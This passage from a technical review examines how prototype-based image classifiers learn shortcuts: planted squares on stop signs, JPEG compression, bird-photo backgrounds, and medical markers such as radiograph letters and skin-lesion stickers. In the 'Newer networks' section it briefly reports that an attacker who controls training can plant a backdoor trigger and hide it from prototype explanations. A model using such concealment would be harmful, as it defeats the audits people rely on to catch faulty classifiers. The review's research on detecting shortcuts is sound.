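Gautam and colleagues needed a better heatmap to find out what the other prototypes were responding to, because the usual one ignores how far each position's receptive field extends. Their method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), sends the similarity score backwards through the network and divides it at every layer among the units that contributed to it. PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique for explaining ordinary networks.

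Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 4.0 to a test image. ProtoPNet takes that value from the best-matching position in the grid, so PRP assigns the full 4.0 to that position and none of it to the other 48.

The vector at that position has 128 entries, and PRP next divides the 4.0 among them. If $d_c$ is the squared difference between the image's vector and the prototype in entry *c*, and *R* is the amount to divide, that entry receives

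$$R_c = \frac{1/(d_c+\varepsilon)}{\sum_{k} 1/(d_k+\varepsilon)}\,R$$

The entries that match most closely therefore get most of the credit. With three entries, at squared differences of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, a total of 4.0 would be split into shares of about 3.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The formula doesn't distinguish between entries where both vectors have a high value and entries where both are near zero, so either kind can get a large share.

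From there PRP works down through the convolutional layers. Each unit divides its share only among the inputs that raised its value, in proportion to how much each raised it. For example, if a unit holds a share of 2.0 and its three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2, they receive 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The last step uses a slightly different rule that accounts for the smallest and largest values a pixel can have. The result is a map with a relevance value for each pixel of the photograph.

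The journal version of the study, *This looks More Like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), reports that PRP takes 0.71 seconds per map, compared with 0.001 seconds for the enlarged grid. That is fast enough for an audit. But PRP explains a network after it has been trained, and researchers hoped prototype models would replace that kind of procedure.

### What the new maps showed

Gautam and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on the model trained with the square on half of the stop signs. On a marked test image, the usual heatmaps covered broad areas, often next to the square. The PRP maps put relevance on the square itself for all ten stop-sign prototypes, strongly for seven and less strongly for three. One prototype's map highlighted both the square and the letters "ST". Gautam and colleagues sorted the maps by eye and found some prototypes that responded mainly to the square,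 some that responded to the lettering and some that responded to the corners of the sign. They left out two prototypes that scored highly even against random noise and so had learned nothing specific.

All ten prototypes responded to the square, yet the model classified 94.6 per cent of bare stop signs correctly. Both can be true because a PRP map divides up one similarity score on one image. If a prototype responds to both the lettering and the square, the map assigns relevance to both and doesn't show whether the score would stay high without the square. Only the test on bare signs measures that. The maps do help to explain why pruning failed, since no small group of prototypes contained the square and nothing else.

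Gautam and colleagues also applied PRP to a mark that was already in the data. In the PASCAL VOC 2007 photograph collection, about 15 to 20 per cent of the horse pictures carry a photographer's copyright watermark, which an earlier horse classifier had relied on. One of the ProtoPNet's horse prototypes came from a picture of a horse galloping on grass, with the watermark in the lower left corner. The usual heatmap covered that corner, so the prototype could have represented the grass, the text or both. The PRP map put high relevance on the text, and did so again on a test photograph. Other horse prototypes responded to the horse's mouth, its legs or the presence of a rider. The maps show that the model had learned the watermark, but Gautam and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes when it is edited out, so it is unclear how much the model depended on it.

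A clearer picture can still be unfaithful to the model, so they also ran a pixel-restoring test like the one Carmichael and colleagues later used. Across 50 stop signs, similarity to the prototypes rose faster when they restored pixels in the order given by PRP than in the order given by the usual heatmap, both with and without the square.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion by deleting pixels instead. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, they removed up to 2 per cent of an image, starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest, and measured how far the match weakened. They used photographs of birds and cars, and tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which feeds its prototype matches into a decision tree. PRP and SmoothGrad both identified the important pixels better than the enlarged grid did. SmoothGrad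 is a simpler method that averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image. In one example from a later version, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), deleting 0.3 per cent of the image in PRP's order cut the similarity score, while deleting pixels in the usual heatmap's order had little or no effect.

Xu-Darme and colleagues add that an imprecise heatmap can raise a false alarm. In one of their examples, the model appears to be comparing tree branches in the usual heatmap, but the bird also contributes to the match. An inspector relying on that heatmap might prune a useful prototype.

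### Using the maps to find the marked images

Because pruning had failed, Gautam and colleagues proposed finding the training images with the mark, removing them and training again. Each training image of a stop sign has ten PRP maps, one per prototype, which they treated as ten views of the image. They shrank the maps to 80 by 80 pixels and used multi-view clustering algorithms to split the images into two groups, without labels showing which images had the square.

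The journal version compares three approaches. Co-Reg groups the images separately by each prototype's maps and pushes the groupings towards agreement. CoMVC trains a neural network to combine the views. SpRAy, an older tool, uses a single map per image. The table gives the average share of images each approach grouped correctly and the F1 score for the marked group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the algorithm finds most of the marked images and flags few clean ones.

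| Training set | Co-Reg | CoMVC | SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 50% of stop signs | 99.6%, 0.99 | 99.99%, 0.99 | 54.1%, 0.68 |
| Square on 20% of stop signs | 94.5%, 0.86 | 82.3%, 0.75 | 75.9%, 0.08 |
| Backdoor | 99.4%, 0.98 | 66.9%, 0.76 | 83.2%, 0.21 |

When only 20 per cent of the images have the square, labelling every image clean would be right 80 per cent of the time. CoMVC barely beat that on average, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 20.5 points across repeats. The preprint had reported 97.3 per cent for the same method on the same task, without repeats. Co-Reg gave the same accuracy every time, and its result is more convincing.

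Combining the views mattered. With the square on half of the signs, the best grouping from a single prototype's maps separated only 53 clean images and left the other 643 grouped with all 696 marked ones. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on ordinary networks and report that it also struggles there when the cue is complex or when very few images lack it.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to look at the two groups and decide what separates them, and they leave the case of several artifacts in one class to future work. Their method also can't fix the model that the square damaged most, because every stop sign in its training set has the square, which leaves no clean group to keep. For the other training sets, neither version of the study reports the accuracy of a model retrained on the cleaned data, so the last step of the proposal is untested.

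### Compression that people barely notice

Unlike the yellow square, the cue that Hoffmann and colleagues planted covers the whole image, and people can hardly see it. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20 per cent, to all the training photographs of those species. JPEG makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces. A similar cue could arise by accident if images of different classes came from different sources.

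They trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different convolutional network, on these photographs. They tested each one twice, once with the photographs of the same 100 species compressed as in training, and once with all the photographs in their original form.

| Network | Accuracy, compressed as in training | Accuracy, all originals | Fall on the 100 altered species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | about 71 points |
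| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | about 72 points |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | about 63 points |

The last column follows from the other two. The photographs of the 100 untouched species are identical in both tests, so the model's accuracy on them can't change, and the whole drop must come from the altered species. If the altered species make up half of the test photographs, the model's accuracy on them fell by twice the overall drop.

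A developer who ran only the first test would have been pleased with the accuracy. The same three designs reached 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 per cent when Hoffmann and colleagues trained them on ordinary photographs. The planted cue raised measured accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points, probably because it narrowed the choice to half of the species.

The shortcut wasn't visible in the explanations either, because the prototypes matched sensible parts of the bird on the compressed photographs. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the model the original photograph, the similarity between the same prototype and the same bird dropped sharply, although a person would hardly notice the change. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the compression did more than scale every score up or down. They show this with selected examples and don't report an average drop in similarity, but they measured the fall in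 accuracy on the whole test set.

Looking at more training patches would probably not have helped. Chen and colleagues observe that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same concept and mostly come from its own class. For one of the altered species, those patches would be similar heads or wings, all compressed. PRP would also have trouble, because the cue is present at every pixel and the map has no separate place to highlight.

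Hoffmann and colleagues found an effective remedy, but it requires already suspecting compression. They trained new models with every image given a 50 per cent chance of compression, so that compression no longer reliably indicated the species. ResNet-34 then scored 76.6 per cent on the partly compressed test and 77.7 per cent on the originals; the two results had previously been 36 points apart. Compression still affected the similarity scores somewhat.

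### Newer networks

Experiments from 2025 extend these findings to newer designs, though none directly repeats the stop-sign study. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, for instance, uses coloured squares on photographs of birds to test ways of editing a trained model.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, planted a backdoor in a PIP-Net that classified skin lesions with 85 per cent accuracy. When they did not try to hide the trigger, one prototype highlighted it, so an inspector could have caught it. They then showed that an attacker who controls training can conceal the trigger, so that the explanation looks the same as before or points to evidence that contradicts the prediction. Accidental shortcuts are not deliberately hidden, so the unconcealed backdoor is a better guide to them. But because a trigger can be concealed, normal-looking prototypes do not prove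 that a model is sound.

*Tell me why* (2025) reports a test on synthetic images built from known features that distinguish the classes. PIP-Net scored zero on the measure of how well an explanation reflects the model's reliance on those features. Its prototypes often failed to highlight what the model had used, even though they were very consistent and looked good to human assessors. ProtoViT, a prototype model built on a vision transformer, performed well across a range of measures, so the weakness isn't equally severe in every design.

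### How far the results generalise

The experimenter chooses how strong a planted cue is, so these studies can't show how often real datasets contain one that does comparable damage. The stop-sign results depend heavily on that choice. Removing the square at test time lowered accuracy by 93.5 points when every training stop sign had carried it, 5.4 points when half had, and 3.9 points (from 99.7 to 95.8 per cent) when a fifth had. Gautam and colleagues tested nothing between half and all, where the damage must rise steeply, and they report one accuracy figure per condition without indicating how much it would vary if they retrained the model.

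The planted cues are also unusually consistent. The yellow square has the same colour and shape every time and, outside the backdoor run, never appears on another class of training sign. Grass behind a cow varies from picture to picture, appears behind other animals and is sometimes missing, so a model might learn it more slowly or combine it with features of the cow. The JPEG experiment shows that an almost invisible cue can still dominate, but that cue was also perfectly consistent because every training photograph of the chosen species was compressed to the same setting.

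A sticky note is clearly not part of what "stop sign" means, whereas there is disagreement about whether the white lines that PIP-Net matched in hip X-rays are part of their class.

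## How often prototypes fall on the background in ordinary photographs

Most tests of prototype models use CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The natural backgrounds in these photographs, such as branches, water and sky, can help to separate the species. CUB-200 includes a mask for each photograph showing which pixels belong to the bird, so researchers can count how often a prototype's patch misses the bird. In one comparison, the share of prototypes that seemed to miss the bird ranged from under 1 per cent to more than a third, depending on the model and on how the software drew the patch.

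### Measuring the overlap

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a variant in which several classes can share a prototype. They cropped the photographs to the bird's bounding box, so "background" here means whatever remained inside the crop. For each test photograph they took the five prototypes with the highest similarity scores, drew their heatmaps with PRP (the method that traces a match back to the pixels) and kept the top 5 per cent of pixels in each. If *V* is the set of highlighted pixels and *M* the set of pixels that belong to the bird, then:

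$$\text{Object overlap} = \frac{|V \cap M|}{|M|} \qquad\qquad \text{Background overlap} = 1-\frac{|V \cap M|}{|V|}$$

For example, the highlighted top 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels. If the bird occupies 20,000 pixels and 1,500 of the highlighted pixels lie on it, the object overlap is 7.5 per cent and the background overlap is 40 per cent.

Schlinge and colleagues count a low object overlap as good because it means the prototype picks out a part of the bird instead of the whole animal. But a prototype that sits entirely on a branch has an object overlap of zero, so object overlap means little without background overlap. Background overlap depends on how much of the picture is background. In the example, the background fills about 60 per cent of the image, so pixels chosen at random would have a background overlap of about 60 per cent, and a prototype with 40 per cent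 does better than chance.

Their third measure, the inside-outside relevance difference (IORD), is the average relevance of the highlighted pixels on the bird minus the average relevance of those off it. A positive score means that the highlighted bird pixels are, on average, more relevant than the highlighted background pixels. Because it compares averages, IORD ignores area. If 2,000 bird pixels and 200 background pixels all have a relevance of 0.4, IORD is zero, although the bird accounts for about 91% of the total relevance.

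Schlinge and colleagues plot the overlap and IORD scores on a chart with rescaled axes and don't list the numbers, so the order of the models is clearer than the differences between their scores.

| Model | Prototypes in use | Accuracy | Background overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000, each for one species | 70.2% | Lowest |
| PIP-Net | about 858, shared | 74.0% | Middle |
| ProtoPool | 205, shared | 67.3% | Highest |

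IORD was nearly identical for all three, which Schlinge and colleagues interpret as a roughly even balance between bird and background. Because IORD ignores area, this balance describes typical pixels, not how much of each match came from the background. The object overlaps also depend on the drawing method. An earlier study that used ProtoPNet's enlarged grid found much higher values, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute to the grid highlighting large areas while PRP highlights many small ones.

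PIP-Net was the most accurate model even though its prototypes overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's did. This is possible because the test photographs have the same kinds of background as the training photographs.

Another common measure, consistency, is how reliably a prototype lands on the same part of the bird. It detects background prototypes poorly. Carmichael and colleagues point out that CUB-200's annotations cover 15 parts, all of them parts of the bird, while prototypes also represent oceans, tree branches and human hands. The measure matches a prototype to any part inside a window 72 pixels wide, so a prototype that responds to the branch under a bird's feet could score well as a consistent "leg" prototype.

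### Why shared prototypes drift to the background

Schlinge and colleagues suggest that the prototypes in ProtoPool and PIP-Net overlap the background more because these models share prototypes among species, and many species appear in the same surroundings.

ProtoPNet's separation loss discourages prototypes of anything that several species share, such as water. ProtoPool also uses a separation loss, but it can assign the same prototype to several species. If the water prototype is assigned to all the gulls and terns, matching the water in a photograph of a tern helps to satisfy the clustering loss and incurs no separation penalty. ProtoPool has only 205 prototypes for 200 species, and each species needs several, so training favours features that many species have in common.

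PIP-Net learns background prototypes in a different way. The first phase of its training uses no class labels, so leaves and ripples can become prototypes as easily as feathers. Once training uses labels, a water prototype can get a positive weight for every species that is often photographed on water.

A shared water prototype can't separate a gull from a tern, but it can make woodpeckers less likely, which leaves fewer species for the other prototypes to distinguish. It is therefore less dangerous for any one species than a sky prototype used only for that species, though it can affect many more predictions.

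Another apparent weakness of ProtoPool is that most of its prototypes respond to almost everything. On a typical bird photograph, about 168 of the 205 score at least a tenth as high as the best match. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the prototypes hold too little information about particular species.

### Why pruning changed so little

Chen and colleagues' pruning rule was meant to address this problem by removing prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. When Schlinge and colleagues applied it to ProtoPNet, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes, but the background overlap hardly changed.

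One reason is that the rule doesn't use the location of the patches. It misses backgrounds that go with a single species, and it may remove a patch of brown wing that several sparrows share. The weights in the last layer provide some evidence that the rule was removing the wrong prototypes. Shared background prototypes should be linked to many species, so removing them should raise the proportion of weights that are zero, but that proportion fell slightly, from 99.3 to 99.1 per cent.

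The model also had many prototypes that could replace the pruned ones. On a typical photograph, about 1,350 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the best match before pruning, and about 1,260 still did afterward. The overlap measure uses only the top five, so if pruning removes one of them, the sixth takes its place. The average will barely change if the replacement overlaps the background just as much.

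Accuracy on the birds fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent after pruning. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the removed prototypes, which they presume were mostly on the background, had been contributing to the classification. They may be right, but the standard deviation across their four training runs was 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after, so the 1.1-point fall could easily be noise. Later designs instead try to keep prototypes off the background during training. *Diverse by Design* (2026), for example, uses a loss that penalises activation outside the bird.

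### How much of it is a drawing error

A patch can also appear to lie on the background because the software drew it in the wrong place, as in the tree-branch example from Xu-Darme and colleagues. Their paper *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* measures how often this happens.

They trained ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (which feeds its matches into a decision tree) on CUB-200 and drew the patches with the usual enlarged grid, with PRP and with SmoothGrad. They called a patch irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of it lay within the mask of the bird. They did this for the prototypes' own patches and for the patches that matched them in test photographs. Along each row of the table, only the drawing method changes.

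| Share of patches with under 5% on the bird | Enlarged grid | PRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| ProtoTree, test patches | 51.9% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, prototypes | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, test patches | 23.3% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, prototypes | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, test patches | 8.8% | 8.0% | 6.1% |

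Almost 99 per cent fewer ProtoTree prototypes seem to miss the bird when PRP replaces the enlarged grid. For ProtoPNet, the number falls by about a third with either network. The number of test patches that seem to miss the bird falls by less than a tenth in the ResNet50 version.

The heatmap made by enlarging ProtoTree's grid was especially unreliable. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels in the heatmap's order, a prototype's match kept 98 per cent of its strength on average, compared with 99 per cent when they deleted pixels at random. ProtoTree also used whole photographs, whereas ProtoPNet used crops, where a misplaced patch is more likely to touch the bird.

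PRP was better but far from perfect on ProtoTree, since deleting pixels in the order PRP ranked them still left 78 per cent of the match. The 0.5 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the true rate, especially as SmoothGrad gives 8.7 per cent. The 5 per cent threshold is also lenient, because a patch that is nine tenths foliage and one tenth tail counts as relevant. PRP also highlights scattered spots, so a crop drawn around them may include some of the bird only because the crop is large.

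The opposite error also happens. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) shows a ProtoPNet heatmap that highlights irrelevant parts of the background, but the rectangle drawn from it includes part of the foreground. A user who saw only the rectangle would probably approve the prototype.

Schlinge and colleagues used PRP throughout, so drawing errors don't explain away their results. They also used a different measure. A prototype with half its highlighted pixels on a wing and half on the water has a background overlap of 50 per cent but easily passes the 5 per cent test, so a model can have very few prototypes that miss the bird altogether and many that take in some of its surroundings. With VGG19, about a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes still missed the bird almost completely under either of the better drawing methods, so drawing errors are unlikely to be the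 whole problem for that model.

### From a patch on the background to a wrong answer

It is tempting to go straight from "this patch shows a branch" to "this model will fail on birds that aren't on branches". That runs together three claims:

- The patch lies on the background.
- The class score depends on the background.
- That dependence makes the model less accurate on photographs taken elsewhere.

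Overlap with a mask directly measures only the patch's location. A prototype on a branch may have a last-layer weight close to zero, so that the branch hardly affects the score. A prototype on a wing can also depend on the branch through its receptive field. Establishing that the model depends on the background requires changing what is behind the bird, keeping the bird the same, and running the model again. Sacha and colleagues altered everything outside a box, including the rest of the bird, so their experiment doesn't isolate the background.

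A classifier that depends on the background doesn't always make an error when the background changes, and whether it does can depend on what the new background is. Suppose a photograph shows a gull whose body adds 6.0 to the score for "gull" and 4.0 to the score for "woodpecker" (these numbers and those below are invented). The gull class also has a water prototype, and the woodpecker class has a bark prototype. Each adds 3.0 to its class's score when its background is present and 0.5 when it is absent.

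| Background behind the same gull | Score for gull | Score for woodpecker | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 9.0 | 4.5 | Gull |
| Plain grey | 6.5 | 4.5 | Gull |
| Tree trunks | 6.5 | 7.0 | Woodpecker |

With the grey background, the gull's score falls by 2.5, which shows that the model depends on the background, but its answer stays correct. The model goes wrong only when the new background supports another class. A test that just blanks out the background can therefore miss these errors, which is a good reason to swap backgrounds between classes.

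Bontempelli and colleagues looked for the bird species that backgrounds affect most. They trained some ProtoPNets on entire photographs and others on birds with the background removed, then tested both on photographs whose backgrounds they had shuffled among the species. They selected the 20 species with the largest difference in F1 score between the two kinds of model. They then used the five most affected of these to test a way of correcting prototypes with user feedback.

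Comparing the two kinds of training is useful because shuffled photographs may be harder for any model, if only because the edges and lighting look wrong. A model trained without backgrounds can't have learned which background goes with which species, so it provides a baseline, though an imperfect one. It has also had no practice at ignoring clutter and may do badly on the shuffled photographs for that reason. The gap between the two models would then understate the harm that the backgrounds did.

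For the five chosen species, the prototypes were consistent with the test. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned prototypes of branches for two species and of sky for a third. But Bontempelli and colleagues chose these species to make the effect as large as possible, so the result shows that harmful background prototypes occur in CUB-200, but not how common they are among the other 195 species.

Extra background may not help these models much overall. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) trained the three standard models on whole photographs and on photographs cropped to the bird. Accuracy was lower on whole photographs, by 5.2 points for ProtoPNet, 2.6 for PIP-Net and 0.5 for ProtoPool. However, cropping also enlarges the bird, and the finer detail may account for much of the difference.

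### When habitat is fair evidence

Water behind a duck is arguably a legitimate cue, because where a bird lives is evidence about its species. An expert who ignored habitat would make more mistakes.

The objection is right as far as it goes. Habitat isn't part of what a species name means, so it counts as a shortcut under the definition used so far, but a shortcut can be informative. Suppose two species look alike, one coastal and one inland, and are equally common. If habitat and appearance are independent once the species is known, Bayes' rule gives:

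$$\frac{\Pr(\text{coastal}\mid \text{photo})}{\Pr(\text{inland}\mid \text{photo})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{appearance}\mid \text{coastal})}{\Pr(\text{appearance}\mid \text{inland})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{habitat}\mid \text{coastal})}{\Pr(\text{habitat}\mid \text{inland})}$$

Suppose a bird's plumage favours the inland species by 4 to 1, but the photograph shows the sea, which appears in 90 per cent of photographs of the coastal species and 10 per cent of those of the inland species. The odds are then 1/4 × 9, or 9 to 4 in favour of the coastal species, a probability of 69 per cent. For photographs taken in the same places and in the same way, "coastal" is the best answer, and a model that could not use the sea as evidence would do worse.

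If the model is used on an island where both species feed on the shore equally often, a sea background is no longer evidence for either, and the correct probability for the coastal species is 20 per cent. The model still outputs 69 per cent because its weights reflect the old photographs. The birds look the same as before, and the prototype still shows the sea clearly and accurately.

Habitat is fair evidence when the training photographs represent where the birds live and the model will be used in similar places and seasons. Users also need to know that the answer rests partly on habitat. Someone who photographs a bird far outside its usual range wants an identification based on the bird's appearance, but a habitat prototype will push the model toward the wrong species.

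The argument is weaker when the background reflects the photographer more than the bird. If most pictures of a species come from one garden, the feeder in that garden predicts the species well until somebody else takes the photographs. The human hands that Carmichael and colleagues mention are another example. A hand holding a bird presumably means that someone caught it, and which species people catch and photograph depends on those people. The hand may still predict the label in a test set from the same source, so accuracy on that test set can't show whether a background cue reflects the birds' ecology or the photographers' habits.

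The same background can also be acceptable for one label but not another. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which may be useful for recognising "winter" but irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf.

The background-swapping test doesn't distinguish real links between a species and its habitat from accidental ones. Shuffling backgrounds puts gulls among tree trunks, which breaks the real link between gulls and water along with any accidental link to a particular garden. A fall in accuracy shows that the model will fail on such pictures, but someone who defends using habitat as a cue can fairly reply that they are rare. Real photographs of the same species from new places and new photographers would better test whether relying on the background does harm in practice.

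Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on photographs of ten kinds of animal from the NICO collection. They sorted the photographs by colour so that the training and test sets had different surroundings. All three models scored between 89.9 and 91.4 per cent, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that prototype models are generally robust to such shifts. That conclusion seems too strong, because without matching scores on familiar surroundings it's hard to tell how much the change reduced accuracy. Ten kinds of animal are also much easier to tell apart than 200 species of bird. Sorting by colour is a rough way to separate places, too, since a green field and a green forest may end up on the same side of the split.

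## Case studies in medical images: colour patches, text markers and acquisition views

Medical images carry traces of how they were taken. Sick and healthy patients often go to different hospitals, are scanned on different machines and enter a dataset through different paperwork. Any of these differences can show up in the image and then predict the diagnosis, much as a water background predicts a gull.

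### How a diagnosis becomes tied to a hospital or a machine

The crudest way to create such a link is to build a dataset from one collection of patients with the disease and another of patients without it. Several research groups did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when radiographs of the new disease were scarce. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call the result near worst-case confounding. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

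Their 2021 study used ordinary convolutional networks, not prototype models. To imitate other groups' published systems, they took positive images from an online repository of 408 radiographs, most cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new radiographs from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain.

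Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on test images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere, even though the dataset had seemed safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region. The networks apparently still had shortcuts to learn because the negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

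DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations for the loss. Smaller models generalised no better. The gap also remained when only radiographs on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease counted as positive. They checked this because the two sources might have differed in what they counted as COVID-19. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

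Heatmaps of the trained networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the small letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test the effect of the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides them by nearly 280. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that about four of these raised the negative image's score by more than the letters did, and that none lowered the positive image's score by as much. In another radiograph, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to lie in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about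 700.

The usual safeguard is to test a model on data from another hospital, and here it did expose a problem. But such a test can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in either collection, and positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

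Even a dataset from one hospital can contain links of this kind, because signs of treatment appear in the images. Many chest X-rays of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) show a drain that doctors have already inserted. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) point out in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that a model that learns to rely on the drain will be less accurate on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. ECG cables can likewise become a cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. How ill someone is also affects how the hospital takes the X-ray. A patient who can't stand is usually X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, with the beam passing from front to back instead of back to front.

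*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that collecting more images doesn't necessarily help. More radiographs from the same wards will show the same drains. How closely the cue follows the diagnosis matters more. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that models' reliance on shortcuts depended on the strength of this link in the training data, which agrees with the stop-sign experiments.

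A prototype model trained on the COVID-19 radiographs would probably show the letters clearly enough, since Bontempelli and colleagues report prototypes of text on lung X-rays. A shortcut based on the shoulders would be harder to spot, because the prototype would show a collarbone and a radiologist would have to notice that it was unusually close to the edge of the image.

### Stickers on benign skin lesions

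Nauta and colleagues carried out the fullest study of acquisition shortcuts in a prototype model. They trained PIP-Net on four collections of medical images, including skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), in which coloured stickers appear only beside benign lesions. Researchers usually call the stickers "coloured patches", but "sticker" avoids confusion with the image patches that prototypes display.

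The training set had 16,998 benign and 2,192 malignant images, and the test set had 2,736 benign and 361 malignant images. PIP-Net classified 94.1 per cent of the test images correctly, but a model that labelled every lesion benign would score 88.3 per cent. PIP-Net correctly classified 97.7 per cent of the benign lesions and only 67.0 per cent of the malignant ones, so it missed about 119 of the 361 cancers.

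The published tables list the 97.7 per cent as "sensitivity" and the 67.0 per cent as "specificity". In medicine, sensitivity normally means the share of diseased patients that a test detects, but Nauta and colleagues use the word for the benign class. A reader who missed their note would think the model caught nearly every cancer.

To find the prototypes that had learned the stickers, they used existing masks that outline each sticker. They counted a prototype as sticker-related if at least 20 per cent of the image patches where the model found it overlapped a sticker. Forty-three prototypes met this threshold, which is more than a third of those in use, whether the total is 119, as in one of their tables, or 113, as in their text.

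They then pasted stickers into the malignant test images and ran the model again. Then they set the last-layer weights of all sticker-related prototypes to zero, without retraining, and repeated the tests.

| Test images | Correct, original model | Correct, sticker prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All images, as collected | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| All images without stickers | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Benign, with sticker | 100.0% | 99.9% |
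| Benign, without sticker | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, as collected (no sticker) | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with pasted sticker | 9.1% | 65.7% |

With a colour patch in the picture, the original model recognised only about 33 of the 361 cancers. A patient could be wrongly told they don't have cancer because the photographer had used a colour patch.

Testing on images without stickers would hardly have revealed this. The model still scored 89.9 per cent on them, and its accuracy on malignant lesions could not change because none of them had a sticker. Removing the square from the stop signs sharply reduced accuracy because every stop sign in training had one. By contrast, half of the benign lesions had no sticker, so PIP-Net also had to learn what a benign lesion looks like. The problem became clear only when stickers were added to malignant lesions, a combination absent from both the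 training and test sets.

Disabling the prototypes to repair the model lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by 0.6 points, or about 19 images. A developer who chose between the two versions on test accuracy alone would therefore have kept the original model, which misses nine in ten cancers when a sticker is present.

PIP-Net's scoring sheet shows how the repair changed the scores for one malignant lesion with a pasted sticker. The original model gave "benign" 271.7 points and "malignant" 48.1. After the repair, the benign score was 0.2 and the malignant score was still 48.1. The original model had already counted the evidence of cancer, but the sticker's contribution to the benign score outweighed it. For benign images with real stickers, the average number of prototypes in an explanation fell from 13.6 to 2.6. The model still classified 99.9 per cent of these images correctly because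 the remaining prototypes favoured "benign".

Pruning worked much better here than on the stop signs. One likely reason is that the ISIC model had learned other features of both classes, which it could still use once the sticker prototypes were gone. Nauta and colleagues also removed 43 prototypes, which they found using masks, whereas Gautam and colleagues removed one or two that they had picked out from heatmaps.

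The repaired model still recognised fewer malignant lesions with a sticker (65.7 per cent) than without one (69.3 per cent), a difference of about 13 images. Some of the remaining prototypes may still respond weakly to stickers, or the pasted stickers may cover informative parts of the image. On images without stickers, the repair raised accuracy for malignant lesions and lowered it for benign ones. The 20 per cent rule may explain this, because a prototype could be disabled even if most of its matches were not on stickers. Some of the disabled prototypes probably also contributed ordinary evidence for "benign".

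Nauta and colleagues suggest that without masks, a person could collect the sticker prototypes by hand, since there are only 119 prototypes to look through. That seems plausible for something as conspicuous as a coloured disc, but they already knew about the stickers before they began, and they don't test whether a person would find all 43 sticker prototypes.

Other shortcuts may remain in such a collection after the obvious one is removed. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) analysed ordinary networks on five datasets, including another ISIC collection, chest X-rays and pathology slides. The researchers grouped images by where the shortcut seemed to act in each one, and found that several distinct patterns with different error rates could coexist in one dataset. They consider prototype models less useful for auditing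 an already trained model when nobody knows which cues to look for. Part of their objection is that most trained models have no prototypes to inspect. Their own method also requires a suspected shortcut to be chosen in advance, because it needs labels for that attribute.

### Text, metal and plaster in bone X-rays

Nauta and colleagues had to find the suspicious prototypes for bone X-rays by visual inspection. They used MURA, a public collection of X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to finger, labelled "normal" or "abnormal". PIP-Net classified 82.1 per cent of the MURA test images correctly using 75 prototypes. Most of the important prototypes for "normal" showed bones and joints, but one of the top ten showed rotated text.

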